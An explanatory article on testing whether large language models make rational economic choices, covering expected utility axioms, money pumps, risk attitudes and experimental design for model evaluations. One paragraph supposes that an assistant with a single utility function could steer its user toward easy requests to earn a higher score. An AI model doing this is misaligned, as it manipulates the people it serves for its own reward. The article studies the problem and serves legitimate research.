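# Large language models as economic decision agents: whether they choose rationally and how to test them

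## What it means for a language model to make economic decisions

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that responds to a prompt by producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It makes an economic decision when its output determines, or helps determine, how someone uses money or another scarce resource. The person or organisation it decides for or advises is called the principal. Researchers judge these decisions by standards from rational choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that specifies when an agent's choices are consistent with one another and with its beliefs.

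Suppose a client asks an LLM to choose between two portfolios for the coming year. Portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. Portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely returns spread around their average, so B's returns are higher on average but vary more. Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices of this form in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. The right choice depends on the client's tolerance for risk, since a cautious client should take A and a bolder one B. If the prompt doesn't state that tolerance, the model's answer will reflect some attitude to risk of its own. A client cannot specify in advance what she would want in every case. In addition, a model that reasons well about facts may still make choices that no stable preference explains.

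Economists call this arrangement a principal–agent problem, in which one party hands a decision to another whose information and aims may differ. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies the idea to models that shop for their users. Such a model never observes the user's preferences directly, so it relies on proxies such as the prompt, past behaviour and demographic details. Its developer's design choices can also make its answers differ from what the user would want.

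### Where principals use models

Four uses recur: customer support, recruitment, investment advice and policy analysis.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 customer service leaders in April and May 2026 and found that their AI spending had grown 38%, while their overall budgets had grown 2%. In July 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that customers' use of company chatbots had not measurably changed since 2022, although their use of outside generative AI tools for service matters had nearly doubled in a year. Only 24% of service leaders could show a positive financial return on their AI projects.

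Companies also hand small tasks to language models. An adviser at L'Oréal who wanted to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens in 10 minutes and now types a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). A person still decides who gets the discount, whereas a chatbot with authority to grant refunds would make the economic decision itself.

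Recent evidence on recruitment comes from *Recruitment rewired*, which the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published on 31 March 2026 (Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment*, 2026). It draws on evidence that more than 30 employers volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Key findings* describe employers who use software to score and rank candidates from CVs and written answers before any recruiter meets them, including a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. The ICO concluded that many employers probably let software take such decisions without meaningful human involvement. But the tools range from CV scorers to psychometric games, and the ICO did not separate LLMs from the rest, so its evidence is stronger for delegation to software in general than for delegation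 to LLMs.

Many investors consult LLMs, though estimates of the share depend on who is surveyed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026 who owned investments or were considering them. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, around two-thirds reported using AI for help with investing occasionally or regularly, and 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. A survey of all ages by the asset manager Fidelity International, reported in International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions*, found that 23% of UK retail investors used generative AI to support investment decisions. The share was 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among the over-55s. The FCA's figure is higher partly because its respondents were younger. The FCA also included people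 who had not yet invested, and it asked about help of any kind.

None of these surveys covers policy analysis, where an official might ask a model to compare two designs for a housing subsidy and recommend one. The official signs the decision, so people outside the department may see little evidence of the model's part in it.

### From a prompt to a choice

An LLM first splits the prompt into tokens. It then computes a score, which engineers call a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Buchanan and Foster's prompt ends with the words "I choose Option", so the scores that matter are those of "A" and "B". A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

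$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The program draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

When a model chooses between two options at a given temperature, the probability of each depends only on the gap between their scores. If option B scores 1 higher than option A, the model picks B 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature raises this to 88%, and doubling it lowers it to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking B approaches 100%.

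Models differ widely in the size of these gaps. Buchanan and Foster approximated each model's scores as the expected return minus a penalty $\beta$ times a measure of risk $R$, all multiplied by a scale factor $\kappa$. The risk measure is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the expected return, which gives 125 for portfolio A and 544 for portfolio B. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model of 2024, they estimated $\kappa$ at 0.381 and $\beta$ at 0.007. The gap in favour of B is then 0.381 × (7 − 0.007 × 419), or about 1.55, so GPT-4o should choose B in roughly 82 runs out of 100 at a temperature of 1. The same calculation gives about 53 runs out of 100 for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B and more than 99 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. None of the three reasoned before answering, and the estimates leave out any effect of option order. All three favour B, but a single answer from Llama would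 show that preference only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

Buchanan and Foster show that a softmax draw gives the same probabilities as adding a random shock, scaled by the temperature, to each option's score and taking the option with the highest total. Daniel McFadden built his model of human choice on that procedure in the 1970s. Economists have to infer the non-random part of a person's totals from many choices, but researchers can read an open-weight model's scores off a single run because its developer has published its internal parameters. Closed models such as GPT-4o usually require the older method of asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

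Sampling is one reason the same question can get different answers, and a lower temperature reduces this variation. Changing the prompt, however, alters the scores. If the tester swaps the order of the two portfolios or adds a poor third one, the model may favour a different option even at a temperature of zero. A new version of the model can also favour a different option, even if the prompt is unchanged.

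Reasoning adds a further source of variation. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which it computes the next scores. One run might divide return by standard deviation, get 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, and end with B. Another might begin with the need to protect the client's savings and end with A. The overall probability of B is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model could write in response to the prompt $x$:

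$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(B \mid x, r)$$

A model's answers will be steady if nearly all its chains of reasoning reach the same conclusion, but will vary from run to run if the chains disagree, even when each one leaves no doubt about its own conclusion. Buchanan and Foster tested only models that answered in a single token, and they liken such answers to fast, intuitive judgement in people. Their results therefore describe a model's default leaning, which reasoning may or may not change.

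### Preferences and expected utility

Rational choice theory begins with preferences, which are rankings of options. For an LLM, the useful notion is revealed preference, which is inferred from what an agent chooses when other options are available. In this sense, a model prefers B to A if it picks B more often than A. This does not imply that the model enjoys or wants anything.

A utility function assigns each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. In the textbook account, a consumer buys the bundle of goods with the highest utility that their budget allows. Choices from budgets are consistent with maximizing some utility function if and only if they satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

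Most economic decisions have uncertain results, and the standard rule for these is to maximise expected utility, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

Suppose an investment pays either £144 or £16 with equal probability, and a client's utility for a sum of money is its square root. The investment pays £80 on average, but its expected utility is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, the same as the utility of a certain £64. This client would therefore rather have £70 for sure, even though the investment pays £10 more on average. She is risk averse, which means she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. A second client whose utility equals the sum itself would choose the investment over the £70. Both are rational, because expected utility theory allows any attitude to risk that the agent applies consistently.

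What consistency amounts to here is the subject of a theorem from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that an agent's preferences between gambles fit the expected utility formula, for some utility function, exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: faced with any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
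- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to one with the same chance of B, if the two gambles are otherwise identical.

The last of these, von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, concerns the make-up of gambles. It is easy to confuse with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns the list of options and requires that adding an option leave the relative odds of choosing the original ones unchanged. Softmax keeps the odds between two options fixed as long as their scores stay the same, but adding an option changes the prompt, which may change those scores.

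### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

The expected utility formula needs probabilities, and a rational agent has to revise them when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\, P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable. A screening test passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones. So 80 suitable and 180 unsuitable applicants pass, and the probability that an applicant who passed is suitable is 80/260, or about 31%. An agent that answered 80% would have confused this with the probability that a suitable applicant passes.

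Such an error changes decisions. Suppose an interview costs the employer £200 and finding a suitable candidate is worth £500. If the probability that a candidate is suitable were 80%, each interview would gain the employer £200 on average. At the correct 31%, each interview loses about £46 on average. An agent with orderly preferences can therefore still waste its principal's money by misjudging a probability.

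### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent whose preferences violate it can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to exchange an option for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to switch to C, then to B, then back to A, which leaves it with its original option and £3 less.

1. A trader offers C in return for A and £1. The agent prefers C to A and accepts.
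2. The trader offers B in return for C and £1. The agent prefers B to C and accepts.
3. The trader offers A in return for B and £1. The agent prefers A to B and accepts.

The agent now holds A again and is £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the round until the money runs out. When the agent is an LLM, the money belongs to the principal. A similar trap, the Dutch book, exploits agents whose stated probabilities are inconsistent with each other. It is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee that the agent loses money.

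Philosophers have objected that a money pump need not work on an agent with cyclic preferences, since an agent that foresaw the whole series of trades could refuse the first one. The objection is weaker for an LLM that handles each offer in a fresh session, because it has no record of the earlier trades and no sign that more will follow.

Random sampling also complicates the argument. Softmax gives every token some probability, so at any temperature above zero a model will occasionally accept a trade it usually refuses, whether or not its preferences form a cycle. Buchanan and Foster therefore judged transitivity by which option the model was more likely to choose in each pair, and by that measure they found cycles rare in the models they tested.

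People violate the axioms too. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles in which many people's choices violate independence, and in 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky found that some participants' choices between gambles formed cycles. Reusens and colleagues list further departures from rational choice, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how options are described. LLMs show some of these departures, though unevenly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments designed for people. The larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions of preference, but the advanced large models often gave the rational answer on questions of belief.

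## Deciding which standard of rationality a model should meet

Before writing prompts, a tester has to decide what counts as a good answer. The standard depends on whether the model will act for a principal, advise a client or simulate people.

A model that acts for a principal should choose whatever best serves the principal's goals. A model that advises a client leaves the decision to her, so its advice should fit her circumstances without simply repeating her inclinations. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a client who is cautious about both each short-term investment and how much money she will have at retirement. Very safe investments may leave her short at retirement, and a good adviser would point this out. A model that simulates people, for example to predict how customers will react to a price rise, should reproduce the choices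 real people make, including their mistakes.

### One gamble under three standards

Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate risk aversion with a 2002 experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury. It includes this choice:

- Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 with equal probability.
- Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10 with equal probability.

A pays $1.80 on average and B about $1.98. Suppose a model always picks A.

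A model acting for a company that makes thousands of such choices and wants the highest total should choose B, because A pays about 18 cents less on average. But it should recommend A to a client who needs $1.50 for the bus home, because B would leave her without the fare half the time.

If the model is meant to simulate people, its answer is only partly right. This was the fifth of ten choices in which the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% to 100%. People who care only about the average payoff switch from A to B at this point, and risk-averse people switch later. Between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the version of the experiment, so roughly 19% to 44% would take B here. A model that picks A in all 100 runs matches the typical participant but does not reproduce the variation between participants.

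Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, compared models with both a perfectly rational agent and human data. They also found that the answers of GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, depended on the job it was given. Playing a teenager made it less loss averse, meaning that it gave less extra weight to losses over equal gains. Playing a senior citizen reduced its loss aversion only slightly. But when it gave advice, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers. Testers should therefore evaluate a model in the job it will do.

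### Consistency, goals and accuracy

A model can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory with a terrible utility function and terrible beliefs. The theory's representation theorems guarantee that some utility function and some set of probabilities explain the choices, but not that either is sensible.

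A model can be consistent and still make poor choices or hold inaccurate beliefs. If a purchasing model always accepts the most expensive quote, its choices never form a cycle, and they maximise a utility function that rises with the price paid. The same model might put the chance that a supplier fails this year at 90% and the chance that it survives at 10%. Those probabilities add up to 100%, so they don't expose the model to a Dutch book, but they are badly wrong if only one supplier in a hundred fails.

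These faults call for different evidence. To check consistency, a tester compares the model's answers with one another, which requires no outside data. Checking accuracy requires data on outcomes, for example to see whether events that the model rates at 90% happen about 90% of the time. Forecasters call this calibration, and Andrews notes that a model can be well calibrated on many events and still be inconsistent. Checking the goals requires knowing what the principal wants. Arithmetic mistakes can also affect the results, so Ross and colleagues analysed only models that passed a competence test, which in one game meant working out how much money each player would receive.

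How accurate a model must be depends on how much the principal delegates. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a principal who is unsure what an agent believes. She should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent, meaning that whenever she learns it expects a quantity to be at least some amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. This is a demanding condition, and a principal who delegates only invoice approval can settle for accuracy about invoices.

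### The argument from exploitation

If consistency guarantees so little, a tester needs a reason to require it. Philosophers usually point to the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends each axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind. For cyclic preferences, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by enough that it would pay a small sum for the better option.
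2. It knows every offer in advance, predicts its own later choices, and always picks what it prefers among the results still open to it.
3. Some series of offers would lead this agent to pay for something it could have kept for free.
4. Rational preferences would never lead a well-informed agent to do that.
5. Cyclic preferences are therefore irrational.

The third premise may look doubtful, because an agent that looks ahead can escape the usual series of trades. Gustafsson replies with a series in which the agent pays at the start. The agent holds A and receives up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

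- Offer 1: pay £1 and keep A.
- Offer 2: swap A for B.
- Offer 3: swap A for C.

At the third offer the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A less £1. If the agent prefers A to B by more than £1, it pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

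### Objections to the argument

Critics object that exploitation needs a counterparty who knows the agent's preferences and keeps trading with it. Gustafsson's series answers part of this objection, since it needs only one accepted offer. An inconsistent buyer can also waste money when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) notes that choices that admit a money pump are also cost-inefficient. Suppose a model buys 10 pears one week, when pears cost £2 each and apples £1, and 10 apples the next week, when the prices are reversed. It spends £40 on fruit that would have cost £20 if it had bought the apples first.

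The objection still bears on how large the loss would be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites research on how competitive markets protect agents that do not maximise expected utility. A tester who finds a rare cycle in a model's choices should estimate what it would cost the principal in the markets where the model will trade.

Another objection concerns the completeness axiom. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

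A trader could try to exploit the gap by swapping her egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Her preferences allow both swaps but don't require either. To protect her, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. She would then refuse the egg minus a dollar because she had already given up the egg. Gustafsson objects to such policies because he holds that a rational choice depends only on the results still available. In practice, a language model can follow the policy only if it has a record of what it turned down, which a new session doesn't provide.

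Dropping completeness also means giving up another condition on rational preference. Suppose one trade would give an agent three oranges for an apple, another would give it three apples for an orange, and the agent cannot rank either trade against making no trade. A coin toss between the two trades gains it one orange and one apple on average. The usual theories of incomplete preference, which keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, imply that the agent should prefer the toss to making no trade, although it prefers neither of the toss's possible results to making no trade. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough set of options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both independence and a rule against such choices.

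Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, also has defenders. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule called maxmin expected utility. The agent considers a set $C$ of probability distributions that fit the evidence, works out each option's expected utility under the least favourable one, and takes the option $a$ for which this figure is highest:

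$$\max_a \min_{p \in C} \sum_s p(s)\, u(a(s))$$

Here $s$ runs over the possible states of the world. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a regulator approves a drug somewhere between 40% and 70%. If utility equals money, a bet that pays £100 on approval is worth £40 under this rule, and one that pays £100 on rejection is worth £30. The agent prefers a bet that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads, worth £50, to either of them. No single probability of approval explains this pattern, because approval and rejection would each have to be less likely than 50%.

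The defence of ambiguity aversion is that the evidence doesn't support any single probability, so the agent shouldn't act as if it did. But this caution can make the agent miss a profit. When offered the two drug bets separately at £45 each, it refuses both, although buying the pair for £90 would return £100 for certain. Andrews suggests that some people may want ambiguity aversion in a system that faces real uncertainty, and notes that researchers have developed tests for weaker standards that allow it. A tester should therefore decide in advance whether to count ambiguity aversion as an error.

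### Whether expected utility is the right norm for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility is the wrong model for AI systems. The theory covers how an agent should pursue its preferences but leaves open which preferences are acceptable. It also predicts little, since almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, maximises some utility function. For many utility functions, no practical computation can find the best choice.

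Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a danger in giving a system one utility function for all its tasks. An assistant that earns a higher score from easy requests would have an incentive to steer its user towards them. They propose systems that work more like tools, with consistent preferences within each task and no ranking between tasks. The people affected by each system would negotiate its standard, based on its social role, such as that of a good assistant.

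Defenders of expected utility have answers to several of these points. Gustafsson's arguments, if they succeed, show that an agent that breaks the axioms is open to avoidable losses whatever its role. A tester can measure how far a model falls short of the best choice even when that choice is hard to compute. The theory also rules out many patterns of choice once the tester fixes the options. For example, no utility function that assigns higher utility to more fruit explains the purchases of pears and apples above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who discuss the danger of fully consistent agents, accept that developers might make such an agent safe in other ways, for instance by leaving it uncertain about which utility function to maximise. They add that nobody had yet shown how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale.

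The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people who buy groceries or plan a trip usually know how to weigh cost against quality or comfort, and that a single utility function can represent their preferences there. A tester can therefore require a shopping model to choose consistently without settling the dispute. The dispute matters more for a general assistant that has to weigh a client's health against her savings, because the client may have no settled ranking of the two for the assistant to follow.

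### When the principal's attitude to risk is unknown

When an instruction doesn't specify the principal's attitude to risk, the choice can depend on which model she uses. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering. All twelve were risk averse, but the estimated penalty on risk, $\beta$, ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B.

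Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 8% and 25%. Their risk measures are 125 and 689, so the choice flips when $\beta$ passes 3/564, or about 0.0053. By these estimates, Qwen would favour the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one, given the same client and instruction.

A model can ask a user about her attitude to risk, infer it, or use a default. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the right approach depends on the system's role. They think an assistant that acts on a user's behalf should adopt her attitude to risk, while a tool can use a default chosen by its developer, provided that users can see how the default performs and choose another setting.

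Asking a client about their attitude to risk is worthwhile only if the answer could change the choice. If one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, any risk-averse client would take it and the model would not need to ask. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that shows a trade-off between return and risk. In a hypothetical record for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. The wording of the question also matters, because measurements of risk attitude vary with the method of asking.

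Inferring a client's risk preferences from her past behaviour avoids having to ask her, but the model may copy her mistakes or apply her caution about small sums to her pension. Inferring them from group averages is even cruder. A model that treated all of Holt and Laury's participants as risk averse would have misjudged between 19% and 44% of them.

When a client's attitude to risk is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude within reason. She compares this to a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to arrive late because of the repair. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak counts exposure to losses as a harm but overlooks missed gains. In the Schwab example, a client who would have accepted the aggressive portfolio ends up about $500,000 poorer with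 the conservative one.

Given that objection, the most cautious reasonable setting seems too strict as a general default. The model should instead ask the principal when the answer could change a high-stakes choice, and infer the answer from similar past choices when it cannot ask. If it can do neither, it should use a moderately cautious default and tell the principal that it has done so.

Buchanan and Foster told models to reply with only A or B, which reveals the default but prevents the models from asking a question. To test whether a model asks when it should, a tester has to allow a question as an answer and count it as correct when the choice depends on the missing information.

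## Designing the prompts and the sample

Once a tester has chosen a standard, she needs prompts that measure the model's choices rather than quirks of wording, and enough answers to tell a preference from chance. Researchers have not settled on a method. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed twelve published experiments on language models and found that their settings differed widely. They then ran two sets of experiments to learn which settings matter, and they recommend seven practices:

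1. Use the default temperature and fix the random seed, the number that determines which random draws the program makes.
2. Leave out personas unless the research question requires one.
3. Describe a payment scheme like those in experiments with people.
4. Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
5. Ask a series of questions one at a time in a continuing conversation.
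6. Let the model answer freely instead of picking from a list, where feasible.
7. Report the share of invalid answers.

These practices are partly meant to make results comparable with those from people. A tester checking a model for a particular job should copy the conditions of that job, even where this makes the results harder to compare with people's.

In the first set of experiments, a model divided 100 points between two accounts that converted points into money at different rates. In the risk task, only one account, chosen at random, paid out. In the sharing task, the second account belonged to another participant. Wang and colleagues scored each run of 25 rounds with the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when all the choices fit some utility function. The second set covered five decisions in four standard games about sharing money, contributing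 to a common pool and taking risks. Wang and colleagues ran each condition 100 times on four non-reasoning models. The table gives the average CCEI scores.

| Model | Task | One question at a time, free answer | All 25 questions in one prompt | One question at a time, 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
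| DeepSeek-V3 | Sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

### Fix the model version and settings

The tester first records exactly which model she is testing, because developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) summarises research by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. By contrast, *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4's average answer was 19.00 in both April and October 2024.

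A dated model version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, is safer than a general name, because the model behind a general name can change. An open-weight model is safer still, since the tester can keep a copy. A tester who has neither can repeat a few prompts at the start and end of the test to check whether the model has changed.

The tester also has to choose a temperature. Three of the twelve studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed used 0 and five used 1. A temperature of 0 makes answers easier to reproduce, although small numerical differences between computers can still alter them. But it hides how close a choice was, because the model always picks the option with the higher score. The default temperature shows what most users will see. Wang and colleagues found that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no difference to the CCEI scores of their four models. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan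 note in *Large Language Models* (2024) that users cannot set the temperature of many reasoning models, so some randomness will remain.

### Write the task

Experimental economists usually keep their instructions neutral, because a hint about the expected answer can change the answer people give. Wang and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which the sentence "Note that he relies on you" made people more generous. But the prompts of a model used for purchasing will contain suppliers' names and the company's instructions, which may also influence its choices. The tester can write a neutral and a realistic version of each prompt and compare the results.

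Listing the options makes answers easy to score but can also change the answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced free answers with 21 listed options, the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not change significantly, but those of Llama and Qwen fell in both tasks. In the games, the list significantly changed the answers in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and decision. Free answers are therefore better for amounts of money. If the model's job will involve choosing from a list, such as three quotes from suppliers, the test should include one.

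Comprehension questions, like Ross and colleagues' competence test, show whether a model misread the payoffs. Examples may help the model understand the task, but they can also influence its choices. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding an example to the prompt affected CCEI scores in the sharing task but not in the risk task.

Economists pay participants according to their choices to give them a reason to answer truthfully. A language model has no use for money, so a payment described in a prompt is hypothetical. Wang and colleagues recommend including it for comparability, though removing it had no substantial effect on their models' CCEI scores. One model, Qwen, scored lower as the stakes rose.

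A model's choices have real stakes for the principal it acts for, so the tester should use amounts like those the model will handle. She can also have the model place orders in a copy of the purchasing system, instead of asking what it would do, and check whether its choices change.

### Check for memorised experiments

Many classic experiments appear in the models' training text, often with the rational answer and people's usual responses. This overlap, called contamination, can make a model look more rational than it is if it repeats the textbook answer, or more human if it repeats the published results. Bini and colleagues gave their models the original questions, which made the answers easy to compare with people's but did not remove this risk.

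In Ludwig and colleagues' framework, a researcher measures a model's performance on a sample of texts to estimate its performance on a wider population. The estimate is reliable if there is "no training leakage", which means that overlap between the sample and the model's training text does not distort the result.

Suppose half of all probability puzzles are in a model's training text. The model gets 10% of those wrong and 40% of the others, so its error rate over all puzzles is 25%. If the tester picks famous puzzles, of which 90% are in the training text, she will measure an error rate of only 13%. In Ludwig and colleagues' framework, the difference between the measured rate and the true one is:

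$$\text{bias} = E\left[\left(\frac{P(t_r \mid r\ \text{chosen})}{P(t_r)} - 1\right)\ell_r\right]$$

$t_r$ indicates whether puzzle $r$ is in the training text, and $\ell_r$ is the model's error rate on it. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for puzzles in the training text and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the rest. The bias is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = −12 percentage points.

Drawing puzzles at random from the whole population removes the bias, because whether a puzzle is chosen then doesn't depend on whether the model trained on it. The tester would then measure 25%. But an employer whose problems are all new needs the 40% figure, which only puzzles outside the training text will reveal. Ludwig and colleagues suggest using an open-weight model with texts published after its release, or documents that were never public.

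A tester can check whether a model has memorised a passage by giving it the first half and asking for the rest. When Ludwig and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, it completed 344 of 10,000 descriptions of US Congress bills word for word, and 60 of 10,000 financial headlines. When told to ignore information from after the date of each text, it still completed 330 bill descriptions and 73 headlines. A model that can't complete a passage may still have learned from it without memorising it.

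The tester can also rewrite the experiment. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes how the economist John Horton did this in 2023 with GPT-3, an early model that did not reason before answering. He translated classic experiments into other languages and changed details, such as replacing snow shovels with artisan bread. The patterns in the answers persisted, which suggests that the model was not just reciting the original text, though it may still have recognised a familiar problem in a new setting.

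New numbers make a stricter test if they change which answer is best. In Holt and Laury's experiment, the risky option pays more on average from the fifth choice onwards. If the tester changes the safe option to £6 or £5 and the risky one to £8 or £1, the risky option pays more on average only from the seventh choice. A model that maximises its average payoff will then switch two choices later, while one that repeats the published pattern will switch at the same point.

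If the model is meant to simulate people, the tester also needs some human answers to the new version. Ludwig and colleagues argue that simulated participants can add precision to a small human sample but cannot fully replace it.

### Choose the type of dialogue and the persona

A tester with several questions can put them all in one prompt, ask them in a continuing conversation, or open a new session for each. A single prompt costs less to run, but it can make small models look irrational. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, using a single prompt hardly affected GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, but it lowered Qwen's score from 0.980 to 0.739 in the risk task and Llama's from 0.968 to 0.756 in the sharing task. Qwen and Llama had chosen fairly consistently when they answered one question at a time, so their low scores may reflect difficulty with handling 25 questions at once.

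A continuing conversation is closest to how people take part in experiments, but the model's earlier answers remain in its context, and it may simply keep later answers consistent with them. New sessions remove this influence, and Buchanan and Foster used one for every query. New sessions also suit tests of a model that will handle each case separately, such as one that approves invoices.

A persona is a role that the prompt tells the model to take, such as a cautious investor. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas that specified gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. None of them significantly changed any model's CCEI score in either task. In the games, personas significantly changed 100 of 280 results. Occupations did so in 48% of cases and the other characteristics in 26%. So in these experiments, a persona could change what a model chose without making its budget choices less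 consistent.

A prompt without a persona shows the model's default behaviour. Including one makes sense if the deployed system will use it, or if the tester wants to simulate a particular group. But personas don't reliably show how real groups behave. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that "male" and "female" personas can both shift a model's answers in the same direction. They suggest that models learn about groups mainly from what outsiders write about them, because authors rarely state their own characteristics.

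### Decide what counts as one subject

Asking a model the same question 100 times does not give a tester 100 subjects, although Bini and colleagues treated each call to a model as a participant. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from separate sessions may be independent draws from one model, but they all come from the same parameters and training, whereas different people have different histories and preferences. In the GPT-4 experiment with an average of 19.00, every answer was the same, so a thousand more would have added almost nothing. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) adds that the distribution of human answers in economic games often has several peaks, which suggests distinct groups of people, while the distribution of a model's answers usually has only one.

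How wide the error bars should be depends on what the tester wants to know. If she is interested only in one model's answer to one prompt, each call is a valid observation. When 70 of 100 calls choose B, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. This interval does not apply to other prompts, other models or people.

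More often, the tester wants to know how the model handles a whole class of decisions. The scenarios are then the units of analysis, and repeated answers to the same scenario are not independent evidence. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that treating single responses as independent participants is pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey research for its effect:

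$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

The design effect, DEFF, is the factor by which similarity among answers to the same scenario inflates the variance of the average. It depends on $\bar n$, the number of answers per scenario, and $\rho$, which measures how similar those answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

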